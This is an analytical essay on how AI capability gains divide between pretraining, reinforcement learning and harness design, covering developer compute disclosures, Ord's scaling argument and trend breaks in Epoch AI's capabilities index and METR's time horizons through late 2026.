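The claim is also more convincing for some parts of a harness than for others. A model can learn to choose the next experiment, divide up a problem or check its work, so structure that makes those decisions for it may become unnecessary. But training can't give a model access to files it has no way to open, or let it remember reasoning that the harness has deleted. File access and retained reasoning made the largest differences in the experiments, and training can make them more valuable.

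Suppose, for example, that a model solves 30% of a set of problems without a certain tool and would solve 80% if it always used the tool properly. Before being trained to use the tool, it might use it properly on 20% of problems and ignore it on the rest, scoring 40%. After training, it uses the tool properly on 95% of problems and scores 77.5%. The tool adds 10 points before training and 47.5 after. The training adds 37.5 points when the model has the tool and nothing when it doesn't.

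Some of the same gain can be credited to either the tool or the training, as with scale and reinforcement learning in the invented two-by-two table. Swapping the harness on a finished model therefore can't show how much of its ability came from the harness rather than from training.

The untrained model in the example ignores a tool it doesn't know how to use. In practice, it might waste time on the tool or misread the output, and adding the tool would then lower its score.

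The same dependence applies to memory. OpenAI says it trains its models with their private reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, as in its products. A harness that deletes the reasoning creates conditions that were rare or absent in the model's training. Some of the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores may therefore come from restoring its training conditions, and the rest from giving it more useful information. A model trained to rely on written notes might show a smaller gap.

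METR found that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 worked about as well in its generic loops as in the commercial products, which shows that training does not tie every model closely to one harness. The basic skills of reading files, running commands and responding to errors seem to carry over well between harnesses that offer similar tools.

Harness design can also contribute to training. Kourabi and Patel report that developers reuse recorded attempts in mid-training. If an elaborate harness helps a model solve a hard task, the developer could therefore train the next model on the successful record, and that model may then solve similar tasks without the elaborate harness. Swapping harnesses on the second model would then show no benefit from the elaborate one, even though it helped produce the training data.

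## What developers disclose about where their compute goes

A training stage that takes 1% of a developer's compute can grow a hundredfold before the total doubles, while a stage that already takes half can only triple. The split between pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore affects how long recent progress can continue, though it doesn't show how much each stage contributed to that progress. Developers of open models sometimes publish enough to calculate the split, while closed developers mostly offer ratios and unlabelled charts.

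### Open models

DeepSeek has published post-training figures for two of its models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3's full training took 2.788 million processor hours, of which post-training took 5,000, or about 0.2%. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

The first figure is misleadingly low, which exaggerates the apparent fiftyfold increase. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on reasoning written by its R1 models, and the 5,000 hours almost certainly exclude the reinforcement learning that produced those models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from May 2025, cites an estimate that R1's own reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of V3's pretraining. The estimate is very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, DeepSeek was already using a lot of compute for this stage in January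 2025, and V3.2 may not have been much of a change.

V3.2 also shows how hard it is to decide what to count as post-training. DeepSeek first trained specialist models in six areas, such as mathematics and agentic coding, each with large-scale reinforcement learning. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which went through more reinforcement learning. Comparing V3.2's 10% with another company's figure requires knowing whether both include such specialists. DeepSeek also trained the model on about 946 billion more tokens to adapt it to a new attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones). Those tokens equal 6% of the 14.8 trillion in V3's pretraining and could be counted as either pretraining or post-training.

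DeepSeek argues in its V3.2 paper that open models have fallen behind closed ones partly because their developers spend too little on post-training. DeepSeek has an interest in this explanation because the paper presents a new post-training method. V3.2 also changed the attention mechanism and training data, so its gains may not all come from post-training. DeepSeek then increased pretraining for V4, whose model card reports more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice as many as V3. The larger V4 model uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the 6*ND* formula its pretraining took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's.

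Other open models reached good scores with very little reinforcement learning. Nvidia disclosed that reinforcement learning took 140,000 processor hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converts to less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its base. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI estimates less than 0.01%. But Nvidia had first fine-tuned its model on reasoning generated by R1, and Microsoft had done the same with reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. These figures show that copying another model's reasoning takes little compute, but they are weak evidence of how much compute it takes to develop that reasoning in the first place.

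The table compares the available figures. I have marked as "rumoured" those that Kourabi and Patel give without a source.

| Model | Post-training or reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | Estimated |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% | Estimated from disclosed hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | Estimated from disclosed training steps |
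| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably under 5% | Rumoured |
| Qwen models, January 2026 | About 5% | Rumoured |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | Disclosed |
| Grok 4 | Roughly equal | Disclosed without figures |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Disclosed without figures |

Kourabi and Patel add that Google spent more on post-training for Gemini 3, but still little compared with other leading companies. They had argued since June 2025 that reinforcement learning was the critical path to better models, so they too have an earlier position to defend.

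### What OpenAI and xAI have said

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, includes two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning in one chart and with more thinking time in the other. OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axes, so the charts show the shape of the relationship but not how much compute o1 used.

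For o3, OpenAI (2025) reported "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". Epoch AI thinks the training figure refers to reinforcement learning alone. In a chart from the o3 launch, the earliest version of o1 had about 10,000 times less training compute than o3 but scored around 25% on AIME, which would be very unlikely if the chart counted all training compute.

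The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that OpenAI's McAleese attributed o3's improvement over o1 to larger-scale reinforcement learning. But OpenAI had also raised thinking time by a similar factor and trained o3 to use tools. OpenAI claims that o3 does better than o1 at equal cost and response time, and longer thinking can't explain that part of the gain.

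xAI went further with Grok 4 in July 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company used its cluster of 200,000 processors to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with over ten times more compute than before. A chart in the launch video showed the two stages as about equal. xAI didn't specify whether it was comparing arithmetic operations or machine time. Processors usually do less arithmetic per hour when a model is generating attempts than during pretraining, so equal machine time would mean fewer operations for reinforcement learning.

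Elon Musk's claims at the launch are harder to reconcile. R&D World quotes him as saying that Grok 4 had 100 times more training than Grok 2, with a tenfold increase at each generation. If Grok 4's pretraining and reinforcement learning used equal compute, a tenfold increase in the total over Grok 3 would have required about five times as much pretraining. The claims are easier to reconcile if the last tenfold increase was only in reinforcement learning. xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba also claimed ten times more reinforcement learning compute than any rival, though rivals hadn't published their budgets.

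OpenAI and xAI were both selling reasoning models and buying a great deal of hardware, and a smooth curve from compute to performance helps justify both. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a different interest when he wrote about reinforcement learning in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. In an essay quoted by Epoch AI, he wrote that all companies were spending little on it, that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were working to scale up to hundreds of millions and billions. His account made the Chinese rival's cheap success look like an easy early step. But it also agrees with the other evidence from that period, and Amodei could at least see Anthropic's own budget.

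### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a large test of pretraining scale. In an interview excerpted in *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on the model, OpenAI's chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian said the company was aiming for another tenfold jump and had to train across several clusters to get it. OpenAI charged customers 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and ten times as much per output token.

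Many people took GPT-4.5's modest reception as a sign that pretraining had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow tested this with eight Llama 3 models. Meta had released them all within eight months, so better methods probably explain little of the difference between them. tmychow extrapolated from their scores and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected from its extra pretraining compute. The returns from scale had held up, but OpenAI had found cheaper gains elsewhere.

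Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Every earlier GPT used more training compute than the one before, usually about 100 times more per full generation.

Epoch AI explains the reversal with a rough calculation. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Ho and Berg roughly estimate that reasoning training then cut the pretraining needed for the same performance to about a tenth. As an illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now get by with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million.

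OpenAI could in principle have applied the same training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI suspects that it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and a large supply of tasks, and a larger model takes longer to generate each attempt. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were doing better at coding. Epoch AI's Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

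The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports, based on media accounts, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI estimates, based on reported projections, that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 may therefore have been cheaper to train but more expensive to develop. Some of the credit usually given to reinforcement learning belongs to the experiments through which OpenAI learned how to use it.

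### The catch-up arithmetic

Reinforcement learning could grow quickly because it started from so little. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 unit on reinforcement learning, then keeps pretraining fixed and repeatedly multiplies reinforcement learning by ten:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.1 times |
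| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

Two tenfold increases bring the stages level while the total only doubles. A third takes the total from 200 to 1,100.

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute for its reinforcement learning. At that pace, the first two tenfold increases would take eight months. After that, the developer's total training budget would limit further growth. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the third tenfold increase would take 15 months and the fourth 19. If each tenfold increase raises scores by the same amount, as OpenAI's charts suggest, gains from reinforcement learning would then come about a quarter to a fifth as fast.

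Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to reach this limit within perhaps a year. In September 2025, it again thought the rapid growth could not last much more than a year. If the figures in the table of models are roughly right, companies would reach the limit at different times. xAI claimed in July 2025 that it was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, while in January 2026 Google and the makers of Qwen could still cheaply increase their reinforcement learning compute tenfold once or twice.

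Even if reinforcement learning compute grows more slowly, progress may not slow as much. Once pretraining and reinforcement learning use equal compute, a developer with four times the budget can quadruple both, and the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that a better pretrained model would gain more from each increase in reinforcement learning. For this reason, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs and to train GPT-6 on more compute than GPT-4.5. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, and they expected progress to speed up. However, a developer could run out of suitable training tasks before it ran out of hardware.

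Developers also have no particular reason to stop expanding reinforcement learning once it uses as much compute as pretraining. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the budget but stayed below a third. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) adds a third stage, fine-tuning on worked solutions. Pretraining again gets the largest share, but the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. With the amount of pretraining fixed, a larger budget for the later stages shifts the best split towards worked solutions. Errors in the intermediate steps of those solutions shift the best overall split back towards reinforcement learning. If this simple model applies to real training, a developer with plenty of reliable worked solutions might stop expanding reinforcement learning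 early, while one without them might expand it to well over half of its training compute.

### Ord on how reinforcement learning scales

In an October 2025 essay on how well reinforcement learning scales, Ord argued that the slowdown would be severe. He began with the two o1 charts, each of which he read as covering about a hundredfold increase in compute. Accuracy on AIME rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning compute, so the reinforcement learning line was about half as steep.

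On a logarithmic scale, half the slope makes a large difference. If multiplying inference by *k*inf adds *b* log *k*inf points, and reinforcement learning has half that slope, the two bring equal gains when

$$\frac{b}{2}\log k_{\text{RL}} = b\log k_{\text{inf}}, \quad\text{so}\quad k_{\text{RL}} = k_{\text{inf}}^{2}$$

Matching the gain from 100 times more inference therefore takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord found similar results in later models. On OpenAI's charts, o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 needed about three times as many to match GPT-5. This fits the formula if each generation had ten times as much reinforcement learning as the last. OpenAI has reported a tenfold increase for o3 but not for GPT-5.

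To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord used earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute, about one full GPT generation, improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. By his formula, the same improvement would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He thinks companies have already made roughly one increase of that size, and that it no more than doubled their training costs because they started with so little reinforcement learning. Another would multiply total training costs by about a million.

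The exact multiples are sensitive to small changes in the estimated slopes. The scores Ord reads off the charts give a ratio of 0.55 between the slopes, not 0.5, which reduces his 10,000 to about 4,300 and his million to about 285,000. Those would still be unaffordable, so small errors of this kind don't change his conclusion. A bigger weakness is that his argument relies on a few charts from one company, most of them for one mathematics exam. OpenAI also didn't specify how long o1's answers were at each point in training. If they grew longer as training went on, the reinforcement learning line already includes some benefit from inference.

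Ord's extrapolation also assumes the slope stays the same. If language models behave like the chess models, a developer that improves its base model could do considerably better than his formula predicts.

Readers of Ord's essay mostly objected to the conclusions he drew from the numbers. One replied that the next three tenfold increases should help at least as much as the last three, largely because they would let models reason for even longer. Models would then do longer and more valuable tasks, and customers would pay more for them. Ord doubted that most customers would pay 100 times more per request. His doubt is partly Greenblatt's question of whether the extra spending goes to larger tasks or to the same ones. Ord accepted that his remark about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence sounded stronger than he intended. Another reader disputed his premise that pretraining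 had stalled, and thought its returns had not become much worse.

### How efficiency blurs the picture

All these comparisons count operations, but developers also learn to get more from each one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

That range affects how we read the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. Over six months, the central estimate implies a 2.4-fold gain in efficiency, and the range runs from no gain to about sevenfold. If GPT-5 used half the compute of GPT-4.5, its effective compute could have been anywhere from half to 3.5 times that of GPT-4.5. OpenAI may therefore have kept scaling effective compute even if GPT-5 used fewer operations.

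Reasoning training can itself count as an efficiency gain. Epoch AI attributes o1's improvement over GPT-4o to a major algorithmic innovation rather than to much more compute. Someone dividing the credit by training stage would assign the same improvement to post-training. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) includes a guess that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% or 80% of all AI progress. This could easily be true even if most recent gains came from reinforcement learning, because the two categories overlap.

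xAI's account of Grok 4 has a similar ambiguity. It claims a sixfold gain in the compute efficiency of training as well as over ten times more compute. If the two are separate, the effective increase was more than 60-fold. If xAI included the efficiency gain in the larger figure, it may have needed less than twice as many actual operations.

Some changes reduce the compute needed for several stages at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists new connections between the layers of the network, a way to process long text with less compute, and a different algorithm for adjusting the parameters. DeepSeek introduced all three in a model that was also pretrained on far more data than V3. Processing long text efficiently also matters for later training, because according to the V3.2 paper, slow attention is an obstacle to effective post-training, in which models write very long answers. A change to the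 architecture can therefore free compute for more reinforcement learning, but a breakdown of compute by stage would not show where that compute came from.

### What outsiders cannot see

As of October 2026, there seems to be no well-supported public estimate of how much compute was used to train any closed frontier model released this year. The figures in circulation are guesses, such as the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that *My picture of the present in AI* suggests for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but without such an estimate, nobody outside the company can check Epoch AI's prediction that it would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

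Training compute is easier to estimate for open models because anyone can count their parameters. A commenter on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that Moonshot used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain Kimi K2, 100 to 200 times less than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5. Most of that difference comes from uncertain guesses about GPT-4.5, and the estimate excludes reinforcement learning for both models.

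A developer's total compute for reinforcement learning would not show how that compute was divided. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, notes that the same budget can go to a larger model, more attempts at each task, more parameter updates, or a better model for judging the attempts. A larger model uses more compute per token, which leaves less for attempts and updates. Wilhelm recommends that researchers report this division as well as the total. If two companies each spend the equivalent of 10% of their pretraining budget on reinforcement learning, one might get much more from it by dividing it better.

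## Breaks in the long-run trend of capability scores

Outsiders can track how fast the best scores rise without knowing a developer's compute budget. Pretraining compute at the frontier grew fairly steadily for years, while reinforcement learning on tasks expanded suddenly in 2024 and 2025. If scores began to rise faster at about that time, that would be evidence that post-training contributed to the gains. Testing this requires a score that stays comparable over several years and a way to distinguish a real change of pace from an uneven run of releases.

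### One scale for models and questions

The ECI's curve comes from item response theory, which also works for single questions. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the chance that model *i* solves question *j* is

$$P_{ij}=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is the slope. If a question has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 130 solves it 12% of the time, one at 140 solves it half the time, and one at 150 solves it 88% of the time. If the slope is 0.5, the model at 130 almost always fails and the model at 150 almost always succeeds.

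These values can't be observed directly, so the fitting program starts from guesses and adjusts them all together until the recorded answers are as probable as possible. If a model took both an old test and a new one, its results link the difficulties of the two, so the index can compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026 even if they have no test in common. Epoch AI also penalises extreme values. If every weaker model fails a question and every stronger one solves it, the fit keeps improving as *a* increases, so *a* would grow without limit if there were no penalty.

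The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI has to fix the scores of two models. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every distance while halving every *a*.

METR's time horizon comes from nearly the same curve, with *b* replaced by the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete a task. That time doesn't depend on how models performed, so the horizon is a partly independent check on the ECI.

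### Fitting a line with a bend

With data to December 2025, Epoch AI tested whether the best ECI score had started to rise faster. It took 149 models from four years and kept only those that set a record on release, which left 17. It then fitted a line with one bend:

$$y = c + s\,t + d\,\max(0,\;t-\tau)$$

The score *y* rises by *s* points a year until the date *τ* and by *s* + *d* points a year afterwards. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for *τ*, fitted the best line for each, and chose the date with the smallest squared error. It repeated the procedure on random resamples of the data to see how much the result depended on particular models.

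| | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the bend | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the bend | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Epoch AI's headline describes this as a 90% acceleration.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the comparison has to charge for the extra freedom. One standard measure is the Akaike information criterion,

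$$\text{AIC}=n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}+2k$$

where *n* is the number of points, RSS the squared error and *k* the number of fitted values. Lower is better. The straight line has two fitted values and scores 48.8, while the bent line has four and scores 43.6. A stricter measure, the BIC, also favours the bend, by 47.0 to 50.4. In the resamples, the bent line won about 90% of the time on the AIC and 80% on the BIC.

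This is decent evidence that growth sped up, but the bend improves the fit less than the headline suggests. By Epoch AI's figures, a straight line already accounts for about 94% of the variation in the record scores, and the bend raises that to 96.5%. Only six of the 17 records came before the bend, and three of those came within two months of each other around the start of 2022. Both criteria treat the date of the bend as one ordinary fitted value, but a search over thousands of dates can fit chance patterns more easily than an ordinary value can. Epoch AI also didn't compare the bend with a smoothly steepening curve, which would beat a straight line too, so its test shows faster growth but not that anything changed at a particular moment.

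Epoch AI ran the same test on METR's horizons and found a smaller acceleration, 40%, that began in October 2024.

### METR's doubling times

METR's own figures appear to show a much larger change in trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that the 50% time horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 88.6 days since 2024. These rates are equivalent to growth of about 3.6-fold and 17-fold a year, which makes the recent trend 2.2 times as steep on a logarithmic scale.

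The choice of starting date explains part of the difference from Epoch AI's 40%. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o had 9.2 minutes in November 2024. A trend that starts in 2024 leaves out most of this slow period but includes all of the faster growth that followed. If the trend starts in 2023 instead, METR's doubling time lengthens to 131 days.

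METR had also changed its tasks. The revised set lowered GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 137 to 214 minutes, which shortened the doubling time between the two models from about 187 days to 148. A correction METR made in March 2026 had the opposite effect but matters little here, because it cut recent horizons by at most 20%, or a third of one doubling.

The horizon has probably grown faster since 2024, but how much faster depends on the tasks and on where one starts counting.

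### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI made the missing comparison with smooth curves in its April 2026 report. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and judged each by how well it predicted the scores of models not yet included in the fit. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on models released in the next six months. It then added one more release, refitted the curves, and repeated the process to the end of the data. A flexible curve that merely follows past irregularities usually does badly on this test.

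Epoch AI applied the test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code that learns to classify data. The straight line was not the best predictor on any of the first three. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The result held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models, all the main numbered releases, or daily values.

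Some of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines on individual measures, so the test can't establish the exact shape of the growth. The pair of lines also had an advantage because it depended on Epoch AI's labels to separate reasoning models from the rest. A forecaster in August 2024 could not have drawn the line for reasoning models because none had been released.

Scores on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single straight line predicted them best. A model taking this test gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. A better base model should help with or without tools, so an acceleration that came mostly from pretraining should also appear on WeirdML V2. If Epoch AI is right, its absence there fits better with a gain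 from post-training and tool use.

The exception is weak, however, because only about a year of WeirdML V2 results predates the reasoning models. With a baseline that short, the test could easily miss a real change of pace.

### Whether reasoning models came too late

In a later analysis with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the record ECI score rose 14 points a year among reasoning models, starting with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, the estimate was 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

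The timing of the change counts against crediting it to reasoning models. The best estimate for the bend in the ECI is April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out. The 90% range also ends before that release, in August. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all appeared between the estimated bend and o1-preview.

Part of this mismatch comes from the method. The trend line in Epoch AI's first study can bend but not jump, so if scores do jump, the line has to steepen before the jump to meet the later points. Epoch AI's two newer trend lines show how large this effect can be. When o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other. The gap shrinks by 7.8 points for each year the lines are extended backwards, so they meet 4.7 / 7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, at the beginning of February 2024. The first study's method can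 therefore show a September jump as a bend in February.

The exact date of the bend is also uncertain. Refitting Epoch AI's 17 record scores with the bend fixed at 12 September 2024 explains 96.0% of the variation, compared with 96.5% for the best date in April. The September fit is still better than a straight line, even after a penalty for its added flexibility.

The individual scores support the objection better than the date of the bend does. Non-reasoning models improved unevenly rather than by a steady 6 points a year. In Epoch AI's September data, their highest score barely rose for almost a year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next twelve months it rose 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The faster rate doesn't depend on GPT-4.5's exceptional size, since ending the period at Gemini 2.0 Flash, three weeks earlier, still gives about 10 points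 a year.

The score of Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, suggests that this faster growth continued. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model for simplicity, but this version of Kimi K2 answered without a long chain of thought, and Moonshot released a separate thinking version that November. The July version scored 140.6. Growth of 11 points a year from early 2024 would have brought a non-reasoning model to about 141 by that July, compared with 138 under the 6-point trend.

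On this reading, progress sped up twice. Ordinary models began to improve faster in early 2024, and reasoning models then added a jump of about 5 points and a second, smaller increase in pace. The flat year before the first increase is uncertain because Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-4's score is 121 to 130. If the true score was near 121, ordinary models were improving steadily in 2023 as well.

An early start wouldn't rule out reinforcement learning as the cause. Developers can train a model on tasks with checkable answers without teaching it to write long chains of thought, and some observers suspected that Anthropic had done this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was unusually good at software work. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek was training V3, a non-reasoning model, on outputs from a reasoning model. Better pretraining data could explain an early start equally well.

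### Changes that arrived together

The later step has a similar problem. Epoch AI points out that, within the same few months, developers began to use much more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and inference compute per answer rose. A trend line shows only when scores changed, not how much each of these changes contributed. Comparing "reasoning" with "non-reasoning" models doesn't separate them either, because the labels cover all three.

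Trend data are more useful against the claim that pretraining scale produced most of the gains. Steady growth in compute can explain a steady rise in scores, but not the acceleration in 2024. OpenAI appears to have used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 set an ECI record. Something other than a larger pretraining run must explain the acceleration, though it could include better use of the same pretraining compute.

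### Whether the yardsticks sped up

A capability index can accelerate even if no skill improves faster. Suppose that models gain 5 points a year in general knowledge and 15 in mathematics and coding. An index that weights the two equally rises by 10 points a year. Once the best models approach full marks on the knowledge tests, those tests no longer separate them, and the index depends almost entirely on mathematics and coding. It then rises by 15 points a year, 50% faster than before.

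Something similar could affect both the ECI and METR's horizon, because researchers design benchmarks to separate the current best models and have to keep replacing benchmarks that become too easy. Both measures also assume which steps in capability are equal. The ECI treats a rise from 12% to 50% on a benchmark as equal to one from 50% to 88%, and METR's logarithmic scale treats a step from one hour to two as equal to one from eight to sixteen. If a model that can work for eight hours needs little more skill to work for sixteen, the horizon will grow faster even while skill grows steadily. Agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker support than agreement between fully independent results would be.

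A changing mix of subjects can't fully explain the acceleration, since Epoch AI's mathematics index, which contains only mathematics, also accelerated. But every problem in that index has a checkable answer. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers can most easily apply reinforcement learning. The acceleration may be real but not extend to work that a program can't check.

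In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks and that growth on real research work is much slower. He relies largely on OpenAI's records of how its own staff use coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

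These rates allow a rough comparison with METR. If success falls with task length along the kind of curve METR uses, the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. That is one doubling every five months, which is much slower than METR's doubling time of 88.6 days but somewhat faster than its long-run figure of 196.5 days. Two hours is also far below METR's frontier horizon, which Globaia, a publisher of AI progress charts, puts at roughly 17 hours in April 2026, though METR considers values in that range unreliable.

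The calculation uses only two groups of tasks per month, and staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, OpenAI's agents improved quickly on ordinary research work. Without comparable figures from before 2024, nobody can tell whether the pace of improvement ever changed.

### The slowdown that forecasters expected in 2026

If the fast growth came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, it should have faded once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. Early in 2026, some forecasters expected this to happen within a year or two, with horizons again doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. Epoch AI gave a conversion of 5 ECI points per doubling when it launched the index, so that pace equals about 8.6 points a year.

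METR's time horizon is no longer a good test of the forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The ECI still distinguishes between the best models. The table compares ECI records with growth of 8.6 points a year from December 2025 and with Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026.

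| Record | Release | ECI | At 8.6 points a year | Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 158.2 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 161.3 | 165.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 162.9 | 167.9 |

The expected slowdown had not appeared by November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. The score is 6 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it, and 11 points above the slower path.

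The last two scores in the table are not strictly comparable with the rest, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. In June, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, their scores were 162.5 and 161.7, although the models had not changed. The index fixes two models at 130 and 150, but scores far above 150 still depend on how the fit spaces out the newest and hardest benchmarks. Published figures for Fable 5.2 also vary slightly. The blogger thezvi gives 173.4 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

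Shifts of one or two points are far too small to make the forecast of a slowdown correct. They matter more for the claim that growth has sped up again, because Fable 5.2 is at the very edge of the range expected from the existing trend. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record on that date reached almost 174. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also scored high, and thezvi puts it in second place at 169.8, about 2 points above the trend.

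The lack of a slowdown counts against the view that the gains of 2024 and 2025 were only a one-time catch-up in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't explain why scores kept rising. OpenAI moved to a new base model with GPT-5.5, which roughly fits Epoch AI's prediction of a return to larger pretraining runs. Developers also now use AI systems in their own research, and METR has found a steeper recent slope on Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI. A few more releases should show whether Fable 5.2 began a new trend or scored unusually high for the old one. One such release, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, is already out, and thezvi's *AI #197* calls it the latest frontier model.

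## Whether progress on agentic benchmarks is smooth or sudden

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of tests, so a sudden gain on one barely moves it. On a single agentic benchmark, however, the best score can rise from almost zero to most of the available marks within months. Such a rise can be "sudden" in several senses, some of which are compatible with steady improvement, though people often interpret it as a breakthrough and sometimes as evidence of a larger pretraining run.

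### Three things people call a discontinuity

A new model can score well above what the earlier trend predicted, after which progress continues at the old pace from a higher level. The size of this jump can be measured by how far ahead of the trend the score is in time. For example, Claude Fable 5.2's score on Epoch AI's index was about five months ahead of the trend.

A lasting change in the rate of progress, like the one Epoch AI found in 2024, can occur without any single surprising score and becomes visible only over several releases. Just after one unusually high score, nobody can tell whether it is a jump above the trend or the start of a steeper trend.

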